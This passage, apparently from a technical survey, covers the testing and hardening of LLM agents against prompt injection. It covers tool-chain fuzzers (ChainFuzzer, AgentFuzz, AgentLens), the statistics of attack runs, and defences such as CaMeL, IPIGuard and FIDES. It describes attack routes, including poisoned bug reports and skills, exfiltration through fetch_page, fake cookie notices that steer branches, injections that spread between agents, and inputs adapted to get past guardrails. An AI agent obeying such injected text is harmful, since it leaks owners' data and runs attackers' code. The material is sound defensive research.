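In step 5, TrustProbe, the tool that Wang and colleagues built to test skills, confirms a path only if the agent reached the sink, the marker was in the sink's arguments, and the program's calls followed the expected route. It then verifies the harm separately. In one test on the agent OpenClaw, the user only asked the agent to use an installed skill. A field in the skill's instructions contained a harmless command to create a file. The log showed the command arriving at the sink, and the new file proved that the command had run.

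The seven-tool assistant needs a different kind of marker for each harm. Because run_tests takes no arguments, a marker can't appear in the call. The tester can instead use the bug report to propose a harmless test that creates an empty file with a unique name.

Testing a leak chain requires two markers: a test address in the bug report and an invented account number in a private file. If the number arrives at the test address, the stranger's text determined where the assistant sent private data. If it arrives only at the maintainer's address, the assistant shared private data, but the stranger did not control where it went. An account number is a better marker than a sentence because the model is less likely to reword it.

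A failed run is useful only if the tester records why it failed.

| What the trace shows | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| The model never made one of the calls | This task did not lead it along the path, but another might |
| A tool rejected an argument | The marker had the wrong form, or the path has a real restriction |
| The model refused | The model resisted this wording |
| A guard blocked the call | The guard works against this input |
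| The marker reached the sink without any effect | The path exists, but something at the sink prevented the harm |
| The marker reached the sink and took effect | The path is confirmed |

A confirmed path may still not be exploitable, because a model might pass on a harmless marker but refuse something openly destructive. Liu and colleagues checked this by replacing their harmless test inputs with harmful ones. All 34 of their findings were exploitable, but 14 required extra techniques to overcome restrictions in the prompt or the model, and five required a way around restrictions on the code.

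### Reading the order of events

Two runs with the same outcome can support different conclusions. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) introduces false information into the tool results of simulated airline and shop agents. In one case, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again, but it decides whether and when to do so.

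The researchers recorded 1,191 such runs. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 runs and only afterwards in the other 27, so it would be wrong to describe most of the 44 as cases of ignoring contrary evidence.

The same mistake is possible in a path test. Suppose the assistant leaks the invented account number and the trace also contains a warning that the bug report looks suspicious. The tester can conclude that the assistant ignored the warning only if the warning entered the assistant's context before the call to send_message.

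### ChainFuzzer

*ChainFuzzer*, published in March 2026, automates these tests for whole chains of tools. Its researchers tested 20 open-source agent applications, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangFlow, with GPT-5.1 as the model in each. The method has three stages:

1. **Find the chains.** ChainFuzzer searches the tools' code for risky operations, such as running commands or querying databases. A tool counts as a sink only if its input can influence the operation. A backward search from each sink then gives the candidate chains.
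2. **Get the agent to follow each chain.** A language model writes a request that asks the agent to call the tools in order. If the agent departs from the chain, ChainFuzzer looks for the cause in the trace, such as a missing file or a request for approval, and repairs that part of the request. It accepts the request as stable after five successful runs in a row.
3. **Test the sink.** ChainFuzzer puts a test input in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads, then checks what happens at the sink.

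| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Applications | 20 |
| Tools | 998 |
| Sink tools | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a stable prompt | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 |
| Vulnerabilities that need one tool | 63 |

The vulnerabilities affected 19 of the 20 applications. Testing each application took an average of 3.4 hours, 11,800 tool calls and 6.04 million tokens, and the first vulnerability appeared after about 19 minutes. The testing takes little enough time and compute to repeat before a major release.

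In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the first version of the request in 27.05% of runs, even though it listed the steps. After the second stage's repairs, they did so in 95.45%. Without this stage, ChainFuzzer found only 96 vulnerabilities. A tester who gives up after one failed attempt will therefore dismiss many paths that the agent can follow.

ChainFuzzer also adapted its test inputs when the model's guardrails blocked them, which raised the success rate on a sample of already confirmed vulnerabilities from 18.2% to 88.6%.

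The researchers checked the 200 sampled chains by hand. Of the 740 edges, 714 were correct, a precision of 96.49%. Chain precision was lower, at 91.50%, because a single wrong edge makes the whole chain wrong. Agents could reliably follow 92.5% of the sampled chains. If both checks used the same 200 chains, as the paper suggests, at least two chains ran reliably despite a false edge. An agent can call tools in the expected order without passing any data between them, so the tester still needs the marker.

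### What ChainFuzzer's numbers mean

Not all 365 findings matter to every owner. For 225 of them (61.64%), the test input came from the user, so the attacker would have to be a malicious user. This is a serious threat to a company whose customers share an agent on its server. It matters much less for an assistant on its owner's laptop, because the owner could run the same commands without it. For the other 140, an attacker only needs to get a tool to read hostile content. These made up 53 of the 97 findings of unwanted network requests, but only 39 of the 121 findings of command execution.

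The rule for confirming command execution is also fairly weak, because the test input only has to influence a command's arguments, not cause a harmful effect. Some agents are supposed to run commands that their users choose, so some of the 82 findings in which a user influenced a command may be normal features. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* showed that, in other agents, a sensitive operation that testers can reproduce is often not a vulnerability.

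ChainFuzzer found that 82.74% of the vulnerabilities need several tools, but it selected its chains because they ended in risky code, so the share among all the weaknesses of these agents could be different. The search also covered only five kinds of sink: commands, code, network requests, templates and database queries. Its network test covers only requests to internal machines, so it would miss all four of the assistant's leak chains.

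Precision is the share of reported chains that are real. It does not measure how many real chains the method misses, and the paper does not estimate that number. The method can miss real chains in at least two places. Its language-model filter, like AgentRaft's, can reject combinations that an attacker could ask for. The method also never found a stable prompt for 175 candidate chains, so they did not reach the third stage. A chain that the agent follows only one time in five would fail the stability rule, even though an attacker who can try repeatedly needs it to work only once.

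### AgentFuzz: one prompt at a time

AgentFuzz (Liu et al., USENIX Security 2025) looks for vulnerabilities that a single prompt can trigger. It writes a prompt suited to the tool that contains the sink, then runs the agent with it. If the prompt doesn't trigger a vulnerability, AgentFuzz changes its task or data. It prioritizes prompts that get closer to the sink and fit the tool's purpose.

The researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 applications that offer a web service, all running GPT-4o. It examined 828 places where the code calls a risky operation and found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 applications. By publication, 23 of the vulnerabilities had received CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for security flaws. AgentFuzz used an average of 3.45 hours of processor time and 0.69 million tokens per application.

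To look for missed vulnerabilities, the researchers read the code at 83 randomly chosen places that AgentFuzz had not flagged. Users could not control the input at 78 of them, and strict checks protected another four. The remaining one was a real vulnerability in the agent Devika, which stores text from one prompt and passes it to the sink only during a second interaction. A tool that tests single prompts cannot find this kind of path.

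AgentFuzz left about 794 places unflagged. At a rate of one miss in 83, it would have missed about ten vulnerabilities, compared with the 34 it found. This estimate rests on a single miss, so the true number could be anywhere from one to about 50. The paper's recall of 97.14% is based on only 35 known vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself.

### AgentLens: connecting several weaknesses

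*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from weaknesses instead of dangerous operations. It draws a graph of an agent's components, marks the weaknesses and guards on it, and searches for paths from an outside input to a security-critical operation. A language model then writes a conversation of up to five turns to lead the agent along each path. Using several turns lets AgentLens test paths that depend on something the agent did earlier.

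AgentLens produced 70 paths across five coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers. Audits took about 40 minutes on average. Paths contained an average of 2.05 weak components, ranging from 3.83 in Goose to exactly one in MetaGPT, so many of the findings did not need several weaknesses.

One finding in Aider, a coding assistant, shows how weaknesses can combine. A README file presented the address of an internal cloud service as a documentation source. One function extracted the address from the text and another fetched it, and neither checked where it led. Aider asked the user to confirm the fetch, but the confirmation step did not check the destination either. In the test, the user's request also told Aider to fetch the address, so the result doesn't show that a hostile README would be enough by itself.

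Lv and colleagues also compared three tools on two agents. In Langflow, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found three, and the static analyser Agent Audit found none. In Aider, AgentLens found eight, Agent Audit found three, and AgentFuzz found none. AgentFuzz had identified 171 call chains in Aider, but none of its 30 starting prompts reached a sink. The comparison is small, and Lv and colleagues developed one of the three tools.

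The best evidence on what AgentLens misses comes from a test on 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found at most two in each of three attempts when run without the rest of the system. The model may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that memory contributed little.

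| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | One prompt | A chain of tools | A path through up to five turns |
| Agents tested | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Agents affected | 14 | 19 | 5 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 34 | 365 | 44 |
| Evidence on misses | 1 real flaw in 83 sampled places | None | 5 of 20 known flaws missed |

The tools can't be ranked by their totals, because the tests used different agents, models and rules for what counts as a vulnerability. The tools also missed some vulnerabilities, so a clean report from any of them is weak evidence of safety.

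### How many runs a claim needs

One successful attack shows that a path can be exploited, even if later attempts fail, provided that the trace is complete and the control run with neutral text does not produce the same effect. Showing that an attack rarely or never works takes far more runs.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each run. The chance of no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

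p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 100, this gives 2.95%, so an attack that fails in all 100 runs could still have a true success rate of about 3%. If the attacker can file 100 bug reports and the rate is 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeds less than 10% of the time | About 30, with no success |
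| Less than 3% | About 100, with no success |
| Less than 1% | About 300, with no success |
| Less than 0.1% | About 3,000, with no success |
| The rate is known to within 10 percentage points | About 100, with any result |

The same calculation applies when every run succeeds. ChainFuzzer's stability rule requires five successes in five runs, a result compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The rule is a reasonable filter for choosing prompts, and ChainFuzzer sensibly uses ten runs per chain to measure reachability.

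These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the assistant keeps notes or changed files from one run to the next, an early refusal can influence all the later ones, so the tester has to restore the original state before each run. The result also covers only the kind of input tested. A hundred runs with one bug report don't show how the assistant would respond to a different one written by an attacker, so it is better to spread the runs over several tasks and wordings.

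Testing each of the assistant's six shortest chains 300 times would take 1,800 runs. The owner can avoid many of these runs by directly testing any guards written in ordinary code. A guard that allows messages only to listed recipients always gives the same result for the same input, so the tester can call it with a few dozen inputs without running the model. The 300 runs per chain are necessary only where safety depends on the model's behavior.

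### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was at the time of the test, and even the way an instruction arrives can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues confirmed 104 vulnerabilities in 11 agents by placing test inputs in installed skills. When they gave the agents the same text as a direct prompt, only 33 remained exploitable, so testing only direct prompts would have missed the other 71.

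Changing the model can matter just as much, as the companion tools in *Les Dissonances* showed. A newer model may refuse more attacks, but it may also complete chains that the older one was too unreliable to finish. Better general ability is therefore a reason to repeat the tests.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a change in a tool's code, arguments or results | Redraw its edges, then test every path through it |
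| A new tool description, system prompt or skill | Paths that depend on which tool the model chooses |
| A new model or model version | Confirmed paths, and every path that failed because the model refused or went elsewhere |
| A new way for outside text to enter | All paths from that source, even if the sinks are unchanged |
| A change to a guard, sandbox, network rule or credential | Every path that the old setting blocked |

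The change in the last row is easy to overlook because it may not touch the agent's code. *ChainFuzzer* gives the example of a path to an internal machine that fails in testing because the sandbox blocks outgoing requests. The path remains and can become exploitable when someone opens the network for an unrelated reason.

Testers can use the recorded reasons for earlier failures to limit retesting. If a code guard blocked a path, that guard doesn't need retesting when the model changes, provided the model can't alter or bypass it. If the model's refusal was the only obstacle, the path needs a new series of runs whenever the model or its instructions change. Some providers update a hosted model without changing its name, so the owner should also rerun a small set of these tests on a schedule.

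## Fixing the order of calls before untrusted data is read

A designer can avoid much of this retesting by fixing the agent's calls and their order before the agent reads any untrusted text. That text can then supply values for the calls, such as a date or a file name, but it can't add a call or change the order.

Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines it for agents as the requirement that every run stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tools' descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. Because tool descriptions count as trusted, a malicious tool whose description makes it seem useful could still be included in the plan.

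Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they propose six patterns for agents that do less.

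### From a fixed menu to a program

In the strictest pattern, a fixed menu, the model translates the user's request into one of several predefined actions. It never sees the result, so hostile text in a tool result can't influence it. A customer-service chatbot built this way might send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Under the same pattern, the seven-tool assistant could run the tests on request but could not repair a bug.

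A plan made in advance allows the agent to do more. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before reading any calendar entries, the model lists two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

The most flexible of these designs replaces the list with a program, which can contain conditions, loops and calls to a second model that has no tools.

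| Design | What the model settles in advance | What hostile text in a tool result can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | One action from a list | None of the agent's choices |
| Plan | A list of calls | Values that the plan left open |
| Program | Calls, conditions and loops | Those values, and which of the program's branches runs |

A designer can also limit what one hostile document can affect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model instance without tools reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its own inclusion among the invoices, but it can't affect how the agent classifies the other files.

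### The Dual LLM pattern

Many plans need a model to read untrusted text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models for this. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes information between them. A request to summarise the latest email works like this:

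1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model handles the email and its summary only by name. Willison allows one exception, for output the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

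Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". The design makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The quarantined model's output could also persuade the user to copy private data to a hostile site.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding a further gap in the pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then makes exactly the calls the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

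### CaMeL

To close this gap, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025. It combines the two models with an interpreter that records where each value came from:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tools' descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
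3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. That model has to return a value of the type the program specifies, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. These tags pass from value to value as taint labels do.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

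In Bob's case, the tag on the address shows that it came from the notes. An email policy can accept the address if the user already trusts it and otherwise ask the user to approve the message. Steps 1 and 2 fix the order of calls, while steps 4 and 5 protect against a false address. A CaMeL agent without policies therefore has the same gap as the Dual LLM pattern. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge as a limitation.

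The tags can also miss some leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program whose control flow depends on a bank balance. In a simplified version, the program sets a public variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never tags the variable as secret. The program can then send an email whenever the variable is true, and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high. This flaw weakens the guarantee, but it doesn't give a stranger an easy attack, because the privileged model writes the program from the user's request and an attacker cannot write it.

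Some successors to CaMeL check the whole program before it makes any call. CaMeL applies its policies at each call, so a plan that breaks a rule at its last step may already have made all its earlier calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a map of its possible states, then uses a model checker to search every path through the map for violations. One rule requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path reaches the disconnection without approval, the model checker reports that path and the privileged model can repair the plan. The map treats each loop as if it could run any number of times, so the check can reject a safe plan.

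*SPA* (2026) also checks a complete plan in advance and extends this to agents that keep data between requests. The planner sees descriptions of the stored items but not their contents, so a malicious note saved last week can't affect this week's plan.

### IPIGuard

IPIGuard, which An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGuard*, introduced, uses a graph instead of a program. Before reading any results, a model lists the calls that the task needs as nodes. An edge from one call to another means that the second needs the first one's result. The graph has no cycles, and the agent makes the calls in an order that respects the edges. It also uses three mechanisms during the run:

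- **Argument estimation** fills in values that the planner had to mark as unknown, using the results of earlier calls.
- **Node expansion** lets the model add calls after it has read a result, but only to tools that read information without changing anything.
- **Fake tool invocation** deals with an injected instruction that needs the same tool as the user's task, such as a payment to a different account. The model puts any instruction it finds into a separate call. The program doesn't execute that call but returns a simulated success message. The model can then treat the instruction as finished and fill in the user's payment correctly.

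Unlike CaMeL, IPIGuard lets the model that fills in the arguments read untrusted results, and it does not tag values with their source. Its protection against a false account number therefore still depends on how the model behaves.

Node expansion would also be unsafe for the seven-tool assistant if its owner classed fetch_page as a reading tool. A hostile bug report could prompt the assistant to add a read_file call, then a fetch_page call with the file's contents in the address. IPIGuard would allow both because neither changes anything in the repository. An and colleagues say that visits to an attacker's website lack real-world impact, but this is true only if the address carries no private data. The owner should therefore exclude outbound tools from node expansion.

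### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often compare these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and online banking. It has 97 user tasks, which need up to 18 tool calls. Its 629 attack cases pair a user task with an attacker's goal, which reaches the agent through text in a tool result. Each test records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. Both results matter because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing.

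An and colleagues tested IPIGuard with GPT-4o mini against four kinds of attack.

| | No defence | IPIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without an attack | 68.04% | 67.01% |
| Tasks solved under attack, average | 54.30% | 58.77% |
| Attacks that succeeded, average | 13.16% | 0.69% |
| Tokens per task, under the strongest attack | 6,344 | 15,165 |
| Time per task, under the strongest attack | 7.1 seconds | 13.9 seconds |

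The difference in the first row is a single task out of 97. IPIGuard keeps it this small partly by relaxing the fixed plan. In a separate comparison, the full system solved 67 of the 97 tasks, while a version without node expansion solved 50, so nearly a fifth of the benchmark's tasks depended on calls that the planner had not foreseen. All four attacks used known templates, and GPT-4o mini is an old model, so the results provide little evidence of how IPIGuard would perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

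*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. In independent runs, CaMeL also stopped the attacks but lost much more usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. However, CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw solved 59. CaMeL's score might be higher with more tuning, which developers of a rival system had no particular reason to do.

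Some of CaMeL's loss in usefulness comes from its policies. Garby and colleagues found that switching on the policy checks halved the system's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

The model's skill at planning also matters. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that much of CaMeL's low attack rate came from runs that also left the user's task unfinished. Typically, the model wrote a valid program that omitted a necessary step. Similarly, IPIGuard's runs often stopped before the final action. Some of the measured security therefore came from agents that failed before they could complete either the user's task or an attack.

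Both designs also use more tokens. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per run for CaMeL and 60,500 for IPIGuard, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, and IPIGuard let through 435.

### Repairing a bug under a fixed plan

Suppose a maintainer tells the seven-tool assistant to fix the bug in issue 214. A CaMeL-style planner, which has not read the issue, might write this program:

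1. Call read_issue for issue 214.
2. Have the quarantined model name the file that the report concerns.
3. Call read_file on that file.
4. Have the quarantined model write a corrected version from the report and the file.
5. Call write_file to save the corrected version under the same name.
6. Call run_tests.
7. Call send_message to tell the maintainer, in fixed wording, whether the tests passed.

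This plan blocks five of the assistant's six shortest attack chains. Four of them need fetch_page, which the plan never calls. The fifth reads an issue and a private file and then sends a message. The plan makes the same calls in the same order, but the message's recipient and wording are fixed, so the stranger can't receive the file.

The plan still allows the sixth chain, read_issue → write_file → run_tests, because the repair consists of those calls. A hostile report can lead the quarantined model to put the attacker's code in the corrected file, which run_tests then runs. Every call matches the plan. The code can also leak data unless the sandbox prevents it.

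A policy against running any file whose contents derive from a stranger's report would stop the assistant from doing its job, because a legitimate fix derives from the report too. The maintainer could instead review each change before the tests run, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that malicious changes can be hard to spot. For example, a hijacked coding agent could add a reference to a malicious package and wait for the user to install it.

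Their safest design for a coding agent limits what untrusted text can contribute. The quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted description, where a method name, for example, can have at most 30 characters. For issue 214, it could return the name of an existing file, the name of a function and an error type from a fixed list. A model that never sees the report would then write the repair from these fields and the existing code. This leaves the attacker very little room to dictate code, but the assistant also loses the reporter's explanation, which may contain the only useful clue.

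Other repairs fail because the right next step depends on what the assistant finds:

- The report names one file, but the fault is in another file that the first one uses.
- The test log shows that a library has changed, and the assistant needs to fetch the new documentation.
- The maintainer writes "do whatever the reporter suggests", so the steps are in the untrusted text itself.

The planner can prepare for the first two with extra branches, such as "if the tests fail, read the files named in the log and try again, up to five times". It can't prepare for the third without letting the stranger choose the calls. An and colleagues argue that users shouldn't give such instructions, because once a user authorises an agent to act on outside text, an injected instruction looks like part of the task.

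### Plans for screens and websites

Planning every branch in advance is much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes a complete program before seeing the screen. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model finds buttons on the screen and answers yes-or-no questions that select a branch. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that look at the screen before every action.

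An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. Web plans usually include a step that closes cookie notices. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the vision model could identify it as the notice to click. The agent then followed its plan to the attacker's website. The attack shows why a planner shouldn't add risky branches just in case a task needs them.

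An agent can plan its actions on a website more easily if someone first describes what it can do there. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Baya, an agent that uses such a description to write a program. They compared it with an agent that had the same description but chose each action after seeing the previous result.

| | Baya | Agent that plans as it goes |
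|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (WebArena Verified, 581 tasks) | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded (WASP benchmark) | 0% | 16.2% |
| Average time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds |

The higher task score is surprising for a more restricted agent. Baya also tests its programs on simulated responses and can rewrite a failed program up to three times, and this testing and rewriting may explain the advantage better than the fixed plan does. Preparing the descriptions also took considerable manual work. The benchmark's forum site offered only 16 ready-made operations, enough for about a third of its tasks, so the researchers had to write the missing ones.

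Letting the planner read why a program failed before rewriting it is risky, because an error message can contain an attacker's text. Baya shows the planner only diagnostics that its trusted interface generates, such as a missing field, and excludes all website data. *Kaer* (2026), a design for teams of agents, restricts feedback further by letting agents report problems only in a fixed vocabulary. The system can change only the unfinished parts of the plan, using a fixed set of operations. A hostile agent can still trigger an unnecessary repair, but it can't control what the repair contains.

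### Fixed plans do not combine safely

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents can be unsafe even if every member follows a fixed plan. In their test, an orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent. All three were CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2 without policies. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

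The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs with and without the attack. But the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into the task message for the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the message as its user's request and wrote a program with an extra call that emailed the data to the attacker. A stranger's request for the deployment settings reached the seven-tool assistant's copy in the same way.

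The repair sends the instruction and the data separately, so the receiving planner sees only the instruction and refers to the data by name. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with the repair. Protecting each agent separately could not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Whether the designs cost too much

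The main objection to fixed plans is that people use agents for their ability to adapt. An assistant that solves 29 of 97 office tasks would be no use to most owners, however secure it is. Owners might also switch the protection off, as they do with approval prompts, and lose the security too.

Defenders can reply that better planning models will reduce the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss under their protocol tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. This is consistent with the incomplete programs that *MetaPermit* found. A fixed plan could also save the user time, since an agent that can't make an unplanned call needs fewer approvals. The planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has explicit instructions to choose steps that need as little user intervention as possible.

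Better models can't fully remove this drawback, however. If the next step is written in the untrusted text, a planner that must not read the text can't plan that step. Current benchmarks show little about how often this happens in real work. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no such tasks in WebArena, the benchmark theirs is based on, so Baya's high score doesn't reflect performance on such tasks. Bug repair has many more steps of this kind, because a programmer often learns what to do next from the code and the test results.

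Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss and recommend building agents for specific jobs. The assistant's owner could follow this advice by dividing the work. Sorting new issues, running the tests and reporting the results follow predictable steps, so they suit a fixed plan. An agent that plans as it goes could still attempt the repairs, in a sandbox with no outbound tools, no credentials and only the code it needs. A maintainer would review the change before it leaves the sandbox.

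## Restricting which data may reach which tool

A fixed plan limits which calls an agent can make. A designer can instead let the agent plan as it goes and limit which data each call may use. In this approach, called information-flow control, the system attaches taint labels to the data and checks them before each call. CaMeL tags values this way inside a program written in advance, but the method also works without one.

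### Who may read a value and who may have written it

A confidentiality label records who may learn a value, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. A public bug report is neither secret nor trustworthy, because anyone can read it and anyone could have written it. A deployment setting that a maintainer wrote is both secret and trustworthy.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a simple version with two levels of each label (public or secret, trusted or untrusted) and a more detailed one with sets of people. In the detailed version, a value derived from x and y gets these labels:

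- readers = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- writers = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Ana and Ben maintain the seven-tool assistant's repository, and the assistant uses a private design note to draft a reply to a bug report.

| | Permitted readers | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|
| Design note | Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Bug report | Everyone | A stranger |
| Draft reply | Ana, Ben | Ana, a stranger |

Combining labels can only remove readers and add writers, so labels never become less strict by themselves. The program also can't detect which parts of the context the model used, so by default it gives all the model's output the combined label of the whole context. A reply containing only "thank you" is then as confidential as the design note.

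Relaxing a label requires an explicit exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a specified release of secret information, from endorsement, which lets an agent treat certain untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

### Bell and LaPadula's rule

The best-known rule for confidentiality labels comes from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who published it at the MITRE Corporation in 1973. A program may read data only at or below its own security level and write data only at or above it. The ban on writing to a lower level prevents a program that has read a secret from copying it into a public file, whether the program is malicious or faulty. The rule suits agents because it holds however the language model behaves.

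Bell and LaPadula's rule protects secrets but not the trustworthiness of data. It allows an assistant to copy a public bug report into a private repository, because the data moves to a higher secrecy level. An integrity rule restricts data flow in the opposite direction and would forbid the copy, because untrusted text would enter a trusted place.

### How FIDES works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, tracks both kinds of label while the agent runs:

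1. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public, and so does the context.
2. A wrapper around each tool labels the fields of its result. In an email, the sender's verified address might be trusted while the body is not.
3. If a field has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the other fields in full.
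4. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. The program inserts the value, which keeps its own label.
5. To learn something about a hidden value, the model can ask a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable. It can also open the variable itself, which makes the context's label stricter.
6. Before each call, ordinary code compares the labels of the context and the arguments with the tool's policy. If the call breaks the policy, FIDES refuses it and informs the model, which can try something else.

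One basic policy allows a call with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it, although the owner can exempt some arguments, such as the body of a message. The other allows an outbound call only if every recipient already has permission to read the data.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send Ben a summary of issue 214. FIDES hides the report in a variable, the quarantined model writes a summary to a second variable, and the assistant passes that second variable to send_message. FIDES allows the call because Ana's request determined both the call and the recipient. Hostile text in the report could make the summary false, but it couldn't change the recipient. If the assistant read the report directly, its context would become untrusted, and the first policy would block the message.

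The quarantined model can also be restricted to yes-or-no answers. The owner may decide to accept each answer as trusted because it carries only one bit of information. However, 20 answers allow 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, so the owner should also limit how many the agent can collect. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their experiments because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them.

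FIDES can block the chain read_issue → write_file → run_tests only if the owner makes write_file refuse untrusted content or extends the check in step 6 to the files that run_tests will execute. That check covers the context and the arguments, but run_tests has no arguments, and in the published algorithm the labels of the files that a tool reads affect only the label of its result. Without either change, the assistant can save a malicious patch through a variable and run it from a context that still counts as trusted. As with CaMeL, either change also blocks legitimate repairs until someone endorses them.

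FIDES also has the same gap as CaMeL, in that its labels don't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap, arguing that closing it would essentially mean banning any call with publicly visible effects once the agent has used a tool that may read secrets.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using one of the benchmark's standard attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either.

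This result is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted whenever any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks still succeeded against FIDES. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded attacks that the policy had blocked or permitted, and those that only altered text. An owner who relies on accurate summaries might consider some of those alterations harmful.

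The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without an attack.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

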